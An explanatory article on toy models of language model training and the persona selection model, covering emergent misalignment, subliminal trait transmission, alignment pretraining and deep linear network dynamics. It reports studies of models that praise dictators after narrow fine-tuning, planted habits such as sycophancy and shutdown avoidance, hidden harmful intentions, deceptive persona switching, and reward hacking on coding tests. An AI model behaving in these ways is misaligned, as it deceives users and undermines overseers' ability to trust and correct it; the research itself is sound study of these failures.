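# Toy models of language model training as tests of how alignment-relevant behaviour forms

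## What is a toy model of language model training, and what is it meant to explain?

A toy model of language model training is a small, simplified version of the process that produces AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers simplify the process until they know its data, its dynamics or both completely. They then use it to study where a model's behavioural tendencies come from, and why training aimed at one tendency so often shifts others. This work is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Toy models range from a few equations to language models with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which count as toys only because the largest systems have trillions.

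### The training pipeline

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Pretraining is the first and longest stage. It adjusts the parameters, written $\theta$, so that the tokens that really come next in a huge body of text become more probable, which means minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

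where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The formula contains no term for truth or good conduct. It favours whatever helps prediction, and that includes some grasp of people. As Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*, predicting how a forum discussion continues requires simulating the goals, style and personality of those taking part.

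Midtraining uses the same objective on different text. Developers used the term loosely until *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) proposed a working definition of midtraining as an intermediate phase on more specialised data, often code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text, mixed with general text. This phase is shorter than pretraining and usually longer than the fine-tuning that follows.

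Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant or agent. It usually opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which applies the same loss to example responses, so that the model learns to imitate them. Preference training comes next in many pipelines. In the classic version, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then maximises

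$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the language model, and the KL term measures how far its outputs have drifted from those of a frozen reference copy. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this drift is penalised. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses less compute. It skips the reward model and raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

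Reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable tasks also maximises expected reward, but the reward comes from a program that checks the outcome, for instance by running tests on the model's code. The expected reward is an average over responses that the model itself produces, so a response it never produces receives no reward and cannot become more likely. The practical advice in *What Broke & Why* (2026) centres on this limit. The result of RL therefore depends heavily on the starting checkpoint, the saved state of the model from which training begins.

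The stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models whose data, code and intermediate checkpoints are all public. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtraining 100 billion. Training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, and 47 of those days came before post-training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar proportions, with 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and about 100 billion of midtraining, followed by SFT, DPO and RL.

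Openness on this scale lets outsiders inspect a model's whole training history, which the makers of closed models do not allow. But to find out whether some kind of text causes some trait, a researcher has to pretrain the model again with that text removed or added. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of their 56 days at $2.75 million, so smaller models are appealing for these experiments.

### Links between behaviours

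Experiments show that training a language model on one behaviour also changes others that were not trained directly. These links between behaviours are the "alignment-relevant structure" that researchers hope to explain with toy models.

*Thousand-dimensional structure* (Africa and Irving, 2026) traces the links between behaviours to the pretraining text. Many people wrote that text in many contexts, and one fact about a writer in a given context predicts many others. Someone who writes malicious code may well be malicious elsewhere. A model that learns this correlation predicts text better, and next-token prediction doesn't indicate which behaviours *ought* to be separate. A set of behaviours linked in this way is usually called a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's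 documents. A person may write formally at work and casually to friends and still be one persona, because persona and situation together predict the behaviour.

The links can be surprisingly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned models towards a persona in one domain and measured how often it appeared inside that domain ($p_{\text{in}}$) and outside it ($p_{\text{out}}$). Across many training settings the two rates roughly obeyed

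$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}) + b,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$, the probit function, stretches percentages onto the scale of a bell curve. Models of different sizes from the Qwen and Llama families fell near the same line. A different learning rate or a longer run mostly moved a model along it. Fine-tuning only the later layers made the line shallower for unsafe behaviour, so that less of it leaked out of the training domain. A rule with two constants is the sort of thing a small theory could hope to derive.

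### Three findings to explain

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is safer to quote because Betley's team picked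 the eight questions afterwards for their interesting results. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect. It also largely vanished when the requests said the same vulnerable code was for a security course, so the code alone cannot be the cause.

The effect has been replicated, but not in every model, so a theory has to explain why it is sometimes weak or absent as well as why it occurs. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and got more of it from bad advice on health, law or car maintenance than from code. They also produced it with RL, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, also replicated the GPT-4o result, but only two of the 12 open models they fine-tuned on insecure code showed the effect consistently, both above 200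 billion parameters. In Nadaf's own runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, the security-course control failed, with 4.5% to 8.0% of answers misaligned after the "educational" code, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% after the plain insecure code.

In subliminal learning, a teacher model passes a trait to a student model through training data that seem unrelated to the trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered the sequences and fine-tuned a student on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way. This worked only when teacher and student came from the same base model or closely matched ones, which suggests that the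 signal lies in something the two networks share and not in the meaning of the numbers.

Alignment pretraining means choosing or adding pretraining text so that the model enters post-training with better tendencies. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up roughly 1% of the training tokens. The share of misaligned choices in their test scenarios fell from 45% to 9%. A theory of fine-tuning alone will not cover this intervention, because it happens before the model is trained to be an assistant.

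### Four kinds of toy

The smallest toy models are sets of equations. A deep linear network, for example, multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, as in $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$, and leaves out the nonlinear steps that give real networks their power. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the deep network learns it differently, because the right change to $W_1$ depends on the current $W_2$ and vice versa. For suitable starting weights, the equations that describe training have an exact solution, which Andrew Saxe and colleagues published in 2014. When an addition to the model rules out an exact solution, researchers can still solve the equations numerically. They can therefore predict before training starts what will happen, when, and which quantity will cause it. But the model contains no language or characters, so researchers have to decide that one coordinate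 stands for honesty and another for writing secure code, and much of the argument depends on that decision.

Training small transformers from scratch in a synthetic world lets researchers use the type of network behind today's language models and still control the data. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built a world out of hidden "steps", each standing for one idea, such as a symptom in a medical question. Each prompt starts as a random walk over a graph of steps, and a small grammar then turns each step into tokens, which vary from one use to the next. A *domain* fixes which steps are available and how they connect, and a *task* fixes which steps of the walk make up the answer. Every task has two valid answers, for example the last step of the walk or the first, and the team simply labelled one "aligned" and the other "misaligned".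 They pretrained a network the size of GPT-2 small on all combinations of domain and task, then fine-tuned it on the aligned answers in every combination. Finally, they fine-tuned it on misaligned answers in one combination and measured how far those answers spread to the others.

In this world the experimenters can set how similar two tasks are, or what fraction of the pretraining examples is misaligned, which nobody can do with text from the web. However, the convention that spreads, giving the first step instead of the last, is arbitrary and harms no one, and Askin and colleagues state that the dataset does not model the content of harmful responses. The toy model therefore cannot show whether malice spreads by the same rule, so they repeated the design in ordinary English on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

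A third approach is to plant a known behaviour in a small language model and see what later training does to it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) used models of 91 million parameters and TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, some of which have a plot twist. It tested several kinds of fine-tuning meant to stop the models from writing twists. Because the behaviour was chosen in advance, the study could also pretrain a model on a corpus without twist stories, to show what a model that had never learned the behaviour looks like. Auditors of commercial models have no such comparison. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses planted behaviours closer to current worries. It gives each of five toy models one hidden habit, among them sycophancy (telling users what they want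 to hear) and avoiding shutdown, and tests whether a light round of fine-tuning can reveal which model has which. The weakness of this approach is that a habit planted on purpose with a tidy dataset may be represented in the network quite differently from one learned from trillions of tokens of mixed text.

Small pretraining runs on real text come closest to the full training pipeline. Tice and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, and varied only the material about AI. Each run took about 20,000 H100-hours. Ettinger and colleagues assume a price of $2 an hour, at which each run would cost about $40,000, about a seventieth of the cost of their large model. Minder and colleagues work at a similar scale, with models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, and compare versions that receive the same added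 text at different points in pretraining. Both studies examine real behaviours and use test questions in English.

In exchange, the experimenter has less control. Nobody knows everything that 500 billion tokens contain, so the experimenter knows how the data differs between two runs but little else about it. Repeating runs is also expensive. The error bars that Tice and colleagues report reflect eight wordings of the prompts, so they don't measure how much two identical pretraining runs would differ by chance. Finally, models this small can't do much. In the main test, they choose between two described actions rather than act as agents.

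### One small theory

Africa and Irving's stated aim is one small theory in which emergent misalignment, subliminal learning and alignment pretraining are different parameter settings. Both work at Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus set up to bring more theory into alignment, and Africa is also one of Tice's co-authors. They want a small theory because the largest models have trillions of parameters, and no available theory follows each one. But they do not believe that either models or people are simple enough to describe with a single dimension from good to evil, which would leave developers only one number to fix. They hope for something in between, perhaps a thousand dimensions that describe how behaviours are related.

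They picture a system of about 2,000 differential equations, with 1,000 for the structure and 1,000 for places where training might push bad behaviour instead of removing it. An ordinary scientific software library could solve this system, which would have about a billionth as many dimensions as the model it describes. They would begin with cases that have exact solutions and add the ingredients of modern training one at a time, accepting that each addition makes the equations harder to solve.

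No one has written the equations yet, but in them the pretraining text would set the strength of each link between behaviours. Emergent misalignment would be a change to one variable late in training that changes others through those links, and alignment pretraining would alter the links or starting values beforehand. The persona selection model, which holds that post-training picks out and refines one of many characters learned in pretraining, gives a verbal account of both. Subliminal learning is harder to explain this way, because Cloud and colleagues also found it in a small classifier of handwritten digits, which has no characters to pick from. A theory that covers all three must therefore explain something about how networks learn in general.

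The figure of a thousand dimensions is a hope, not a measurement. The best encouragement comes from results like those of Wang and colleagues, who searched 2.1 million internal features of GPT-4o and found one, associated with toxic characters, that could by itself turn misalignment up or down. This shows that one important cluster of behaviours can be controlled through a single feature, but it doesn't limit how many other clusters there are. Africa and Irving themselves raise another difficulty, which is that structure learned from human writing reflects human-level behaviour and cannot stay the same in a system far beyond that level. Resolution's founding statement acknowledges that its theories and proofs "will be toy", so even with a formal proof, an experiment could add confidence.

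## Does post-training select a character that pretraining already learned?

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose, with reservations, that post-training selects a character that pretraining already learned. They published this theory, the persona selection model, in February 2026, building on older descriptions of language models as simulators of many characters. The theory centres on the Assistant, the character whose lines a model writes when it continues a dialogue between a user and an AI.

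### What the theory claims

On this theory, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, including hypotheses about whether the Assistant is helpful, rude or manipulative. Training the model to answer prompt $x$ with response $y$ then acts as evidence, shifting weight towards hypotheses on which the Assistant would give that answer and away from the others. The result is still a distribution, so a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) or a long conversation can shift it further. Marks and colleagues advise predicting what a chatbot will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

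Marks and colleagues qualify the theory in several ways. Post-training can teach new skills, such as Anthropic's format for calling software tools, which no character in the pretraining text knows. The Assistant need not be one coherent person, and a model can drop out of character or play the character badly. These exceptions make the theory hard to refute. The claim that evidence could most easily refute is that post-training refines the Assistant "roughly within the space of existing personas", as they put it in a shorter statement.

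Minder and colleagues describe a version of the theory in which post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, so no single speaker in the training text already has the finished character. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the theory does not predict how coherent a persona will be after fine-tuning.

### Selection as a Bayesian update

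Bayes' rule makes the claim about post-training precise. Let $M$ be the hypothesis that the Assistant is malicious and $B$ that it is benign. After $n$ training examples,

$$\frac{P(M \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(M)}{P(B)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i, M)}{p(y_i \mid x_i, B)}.$$

The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by one likelihood ratio for each example. Suppose the prior odds that the author is malicious are 1 to 999, and a malicious author is ten times more likely than a benign one to write insecure code that nobody requested. The odds become 10 to 999 after one example, 100 to 999 after two, and 1,000 to 999, or about even, after three.

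Suppose the prompt asks for insecure code to show to a class. Both authors would comply, so the ratio is close to one. If it is exactly one, the odds stay the same however many examples the model sees. According to the theory, this is why the security-course version of the insecure-code experiment did little harm. The same reasoning explains inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly request a bad behaviour during training so that the behaviour stops being evidence of bad character.

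In real data, careless programmers write insecure code too. Suppose the 999 benign authors consist of 99 careless and 900 careful ones, and careless authors write insecure code as often as malicious ones do. Many examples of insecure code will then rule out the careful authors, but the odds of malicious against careless will stay at 1 to 99, so the model should end up careless far more often than malicious. The prediction therefore depends on likelihoods that someone would have to measure in the pretraining text, because without them the same equation could have explained the opposite result.

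Gradient descent, the procedure that actually changes a model's parameters, need not follow Bayes' rule. Suppose training can change only the weights $\pi_k$ on a set of fixed characters, where $\pi_k \propto e^{\phi_k}$. One step on one example changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\phi_k = \varepsilon\,(r_k - \pi_k),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate and $r_k$ is the weight that Bayes' rule would give character $k$ after that example. The step goes in the Bayesian direction but has a different size. In the example above, Bayes' rule adds $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ to the log odds each time. With $\varepsilon = 1$, gradient descent adds about 0.018 at the start and 0.82 once the odds are even, so a rare character gains ground very slowly at first. Repetition matters too: gradient descent moves again when it meets the same example twice, while Bayes' rule counts the evidence once. In a real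 network, training can also change the characters themselves. Marks and colleagues consider the strict view, that fine-tuning simply is conditioning on evidence, somewhat too strong.

Nadaf found that implied intent has a small effect on the first step of fine-tuning. He compared insecure code with identical code framed as educational, and calculated how much a first step on each would favour misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The insecure version had the larger effect in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, as the Bayesian account predicts. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect that both versions shared, and, relative to its size, a step on harmless chat favoured misaligned answers more than either.

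### Toys with a hidden source

The simplest toy model of this idea is a small transformer trained on sequences from several sources. The sequences aren't labelled by source, so the transformer can predict the next token well only if it infers the source from the earlier tokens.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used such a world to explain how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. For each document they drew a hidden concept $\theta$. The concept set the rules of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits tokens along the way. The best possible predictor of these documents averages over concepts:

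$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(y \mid \text{prompt}, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\, d\theta.$$

A prompt with $n$ examples multiplies the weight of a wrong concept, relative to the true one, by $e^{n r_n(\theta)}$, where $r_n$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If $r_n$ settles below zero, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially. Xie and colleagues proved that this happens when each example carries enough information to outweigh the unnatural joins between examples. Small transformers trained on their data learned from prompts in this way, and the effect depended on the hidden concepts. The proof assumes that the true concept is among those behind the pretraining data. Applied to personas, this means that selection alone can't produce a character that pretraining never taught.

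Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the belief itself inside the network. One of their example processes emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle stands gives each of the three positions a probability of one third. Then a 1 arrives. It is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as a random digit, so the observer now gives two thirds to "a random digit comes next" and one third to "a 0 comes next". A second 1 rules out the latter and settles the position. In general, a belief $\eta$, written as a row of probabilities, changes after token $x$ to

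$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states. An observer's possible beliefs about the current state form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the network's 64 internal activations reproduced the fractal, and the pattern collapsed when they shuffled which belief went with which input. In another process, many different beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between its activations tracked distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) far better than distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). Training on the next token had produced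 a representation of the process that also held information about later tokens.

Later work examined how networks do this and how well. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention, which carries information between tokens, as moving information within the space of beliefs. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) found that transformers estimate hidden mixture weights with a form of gradient descent suited to probabilities. The match with ideal inference is weaker in text that resembles ordinary language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid one of eight states in such text and could read the belief only noisily ($R^2 = 0.49$). The readout was correct 57.7% of the time, against 76.2% for an ideal observer. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) found that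 two layers were not enough when the structure shared by the sources was itself hidden. Eight-layer models trained on four times as many sequences closed most of the remaining gap to the ideal predictor.

Large language models may depart from Bayes' rule even within a prompt. A Bayesian's expected future belief must equal its present belief, and *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate this condition. Also, the belief in the toy models changes as the network processes its input with fixed parameters, whereas post-training changes the parameters. The toy models make it plausible that pretraining produces a distribution over speakers, but the claim that fine-tuning then shifts this distribution needs separate evidence.

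### Evidence from language models

Marks and colleagues draw much of their evidence from odd cases of generalisation. They recount that a model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names also began to answer other questions as if it lived in the 19th century, for instance by putting the number of US states at 38. Another model, trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, responded in German when told to act as Pangolin, although it had not been trained on any demonstrations. In these cases the training data is evidence about who is speaking, and the model's other behaviour changes to match.

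Good behaviour can also spread. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) fine-tuned models on two narrow safety topics, harassment and illegal activity, and found improvement on safety topics that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. Models trained on consequentialist examples also came to agree with consequentialist beliefs more than with deontological (duty-based) ones, so the character that spread was more specific than a generally good one.

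It also seems to matter whom the training text is about. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the internal features behind emergent misalignment to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers with the same content did. This result fits persona selection better than a theory in which any text about villains strengthens the villain, because a story about a villain is evidence about that villain, while an answer in the Assistant's place is evidence about the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) supports this reading, since models trained on stories with contrasting characters took on the behaviour of whichever one was more like an AI assistant.

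The direction inside the network that separates the Assistant from other characters already exists before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that trait directions from early in pretraining still steer the finished model. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be biased, because researchers may find representations inherited from pretraining easier to interpret than new ones.

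Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested a less obvious prediction. If post-trained models play characters from pretraining, then the pretrained model alone should contain the information needed to recognise them. Amram gave the post-trained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 a hidden instruction: it secretly wished to harm the user but had no opportunity, so it should act helpfully. It then gave ordinary advice on everyday dilemmas, and filters removed anything suspicious. For each answer $x$, Amram computed

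$$\Lambda(x) = \log P(x \mid h_A) - \log P(x \mid h_B),$$

where $P$ comes from the pretrained model, $h_A$ introduces an assistant that secretly wants to do harm and $h_B$ a neutral one. The sum over 30 answers, which is the logarithm of the product in Bayes' rule, separated the two kinds of assistant with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking a model directly which assistant had written the answers did not work. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48, and the model that had written them scored 0.36. Even a pretrained Qwen model, from a different developer, reached 0.82.

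The result supports a close link between pretrained and post-trained characters, but it does not show that post-training selects a pretrained character, because the secret wish came from a prompt. Some of the signal was also unspecific, since a header about an unnamed "hidden intention" picked out owl-loving assistants that had no such intention. That header mostly detected the presence of a system prompt. The score was still 0.88 on the stricter test of separating secret harm from secret friendship. The ratios also overstated the evidence, so they can't be used directly as the likelihoods in a Bayesian calculation.

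### Is all agency in the persona?

If everything a chatbot pursues comes from the Assistant character, making the chatbot safe means giving that one character good intentions. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether the Assistant is the only source of goals, and leave the question open. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien creature, the language model has goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. On the "operating system" view, the model runs characters as a computer runs programs, and only the characters have goals.

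The "router" view lies between them, and holds that post-training might create a simple mechanism that chooses which persona speaks. A model trained to keep users engaged could switch personas until one held the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its personas had that aim. Deception could arise in the same way. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows them up to 2020, and its developers train it to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn a version of Alice who lies. Or it might switch to Bob for that question, and the user would be deceived without any persona lying, because Bob doesn't know the answer.

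One experiment shows the Assistant's preferences in text written as the user. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message in which a coin flip would decide whether the user asked for help with a dice problem (heads) or with poisoning a city's water (tails). The message broke off just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while across many variants its pretrained version gave both outcomes about even chances. A shoggoth that shared the Assistant's preferences would produce this result, but a defender of the operating system view can also explain it as post-training strengthening the Assistant's traits in every character.

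The strong shoggoth view has a different problem, which is that post-trained models mostly continue text as pretrained ones do when the chat format is missing. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a request for a poem about cats, given without that format, as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file. Marks and colleagues see no sign of coherent goals in such text, though they don't think the evidence settles the matter.

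### Can post-training create something new?

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without personas. Networks that started from random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level with no human games to imitate. Marks and colleagues still expect language models to reuse characters, because nearly all post-training examples are conversations and a ready-made character is a simple way to fit them. They acknowledge that this could change as post-training grows, or as developers train models on tasks unlike anything a person does.

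The evidence on current models is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn hard chess puzzles from scratch. Some internal features appear only after post-training, but they made up less than 1% of all features in one analysis. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compared how persona attributes, such as gender, affected models' answers before and after post-training. The average strength of the effects after post-training ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times the original level, but the effects generally kept their direction. Post-training therefore seems to have adjusted existing effects more than it created new ones, though it did so unevenly. In one model, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task,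 but weakened the effect of gender in every task.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models answered questionnaires while playing a variety of characters. After harmful fine-tuning, the characters seemed less nuanced. If fine-tuning only selected a darker Assistant, the other characters should have stayed intact, so this kind of fine-tuning appears to also damage the model's ability to play them.

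### The Persona Hierarchy Model

The persona selection model gives no rule for how far a behaviour trained in one context will spread to others. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a default persona, the one a model shows with no special instructions, influences its behaviour under every system prompt, while particular prompts evoke local personas on top of it. On this account, training under a prompt close to the default changes the default persona, so the behaviour spreads to other prompts, while training under a distant prompt mainly changes the local persona, so it spreads less.

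They first showed how persistent the default can be. After fine-tuning with no system prompt, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted every harmful request in their test. When a system prompt ordered it to refuse, it still accepted 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none. Even a malicious prompt got the original model to accept only 76.1%.

For the main experiment they fine-tuned 120 models, covering two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. The narrowness of a behaviour was

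$$\Delta = \text{rate under the training prompt} - \text{average rate under other prompts}.$$

Before fine-tuning, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model's average internal activations from their default position. Larger shifts tended to go with narrower behaviour after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of 0.72 for the Qwen model and 0.59 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

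Distant prompts might differ from close ones in other ways, so Zhao and colleagues also brought one prompt closer to the model's default behaviour. They trained the model under a "Playful Mentor" prompt to respond to ordinary web text as it would by default. When they later trained reward hacking under that prompt, it appeared about as often under other prompts, with a difference of −0.1 percentage points instead of 18.5. Training the model to respond similarly under two unrelated prompts did not reliably have this effect.

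These results are compatible with Bayesian selection. If a prompt asks for an eccentric character, talk of goblins is evidence about that character but only weak evidence about the Assistant in general. The hierarchy adds a distance that developers can measure before training. Zhao and colleagues caution that it ranks contexts but does not forecast how far a given behaviour will spread. They also tracked the same behaviour across contexts, whereas in emergent misalignment, training on one behaviour leads to different ones.

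### Observations that would separate the theories

| Observation | Persona selection alone | Rival prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot denies something the model knows | The Assistant is lying, and its activations resemble those for lying characters | Router: another persona answers, and these signs are absent |
| The model writes text outside the Assistant's lines | It continues the text plausibly, whatever the Assistant prefers | Shoggoth: it can favour the model's own goals |
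| Other characters after harmful fine-tuning | They stay as distinct as before | Persona-model collapse: they become coarser |
| A bad behaviour learned under a prompt that requests it | It spreads little, because the likelihood ratio is near one | Hierarchy: spread depends on the prompt's distance from the default |
| Much longer reinforcement learning | Behaviour still resembles characters in the pretraining text | New behaviour: the resemblance fades |

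Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of requesting a behaviour during training, using RL on coding problems with a grader that the model could cheat. After ordinary training, the model cheated on 42% to 55% of problems, depending on the system prompt in the test. When the training prompt had invited cheating, a method called inoculation, the model still cheated on 23% to 45% of problems under test prompts that did not, with a standard deviation of up to 17 points. A likelihood ratio near one should have prevented most of this cheating. The experiment did not measure whether the model became malicious in other ways, so inoculation may still have protected its wider character.

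## In what order does a network learn the structure in its data?

The persona selection model starts from a network that has already learned many characters. It does not explain how the network learned them, or which differences between people it learned first. Deep linear networks are the simplest toy models in which such questions have exact answers. If its weights start small, a deep linear network learns the strongest pattern in its data first and the weaker ones later, with pauses in between when little seems to change.

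### Learning one mode at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case of two weight matrices, $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$, trained by gradient descent on squared error. In the limit of very small steps, the weights follow

$$\tau \frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^{T}\left(\Sigma_{yx} - W_2 W_1 \Sigma_{xx}\right), \qquad \tau \frac{dW_2}{dt} = \left(\Sigma_{yx} - W_2 W_1 \Sigma_{xx}\right) W_1^{T}.$$

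Here $\Sigma_{yx}$ measures how strongly each input correlates with each output, $\Sigma_{xx}$ measures how the inputs correlate with one another, and $\tau$ is one divided by the learning rate. The expression in brackets is the remaining error. Each layer changes in proportion to this error times the other layer, so neither layer can change quickly while the other is small.

To solve the equations, Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, so that $\Sigma_{xx}$ is the identity matrix. Singular value decomposition then splits the correlations into separate patterns called modes:

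$$\Sigma_{yx} = \sum_k s_k\, u_k v_k^{T}.$$

Mode $k$ links one combination of inputs, $v_k$, to one combination of outputs, $u_k$. The singular value $s_k$ is the strength of that link. If the starting weights also line up with the modes, the modes do not affect one another, and each reduces to two numbers: its weight $w_1$ in the first layer and its weight $w_2$ in the second. These follow

$$\tau \frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2\,(s - w_1 w_2), \qquad \tau \frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1\,(s - w_1 w_2).$$

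The network's output depends only on the product $a = w_1 w_2$, and by the product rule $\tau\, da/dt = (w_1^2 + w_2^2)(s - a)$. Weights that start equal stay equal, which makes $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ the same as $2a$. So

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s\, e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0},$$

where $a_0$ is the starting value. The curve is S-shaped. Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to $a$, then it accelerates, and finally it slows down as the error $s - a$ runs out. The mode reaches half its final strength at

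$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s} \ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right).$$

If two modes with strengths 3 and 1 both start at 0.01, the strong one reaches half its final strength at about $0.95\,\tau$ and the weak one at about $2.30\,\tau$. At $0.95\,\tau$ the weak mode has reached only 6% of its final strength, so for a while the network behaves almost as if the weak pattern did not exist. A network with a single weight matrix instead follows $\tau\, da/dt = s - a$. Starting from zero, every mode in it reaches half its final strength at $0.69\,\tau$, however strong it is, so the order in the two-layer network comes from multiplying the layers.

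Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations on 32 items, each with 1,000 features generated by a branching tree. Linear networks with small random starting weights and a network with a nonlinear (tanh) hidden layer both came close to the predicted curves. They warned that the match with nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

### An illustration with four speakers

The following table is invented. A 1 means the speaker usually shows the behaviour, and a −1 means the speaker usually does the opposite. The network receives the speaker's name, with one input per name, and has to predict the four behaviours.

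| | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Gives safe advice | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Writes secure code | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Writes formally | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The top three rows are identical, so they form a single mode, which separates well-meaning speakers from malicious ones. This mode has strength $2\sqrt{3} \approx 3.46$, and the style mode has strength 2. Starting from 0.01, the network has half learned the difference in character at $0.84\,\tau$ and the difference in style at $1.32\,\tau$. Character comes first only because more behaviours vary with it. In a table like this, strength grows with the square root of the number of behaviours that share a factor, so nine behaviours that depend on character and one that depends on style would give the 3-to-1 ratio of strengths in the earlier example.

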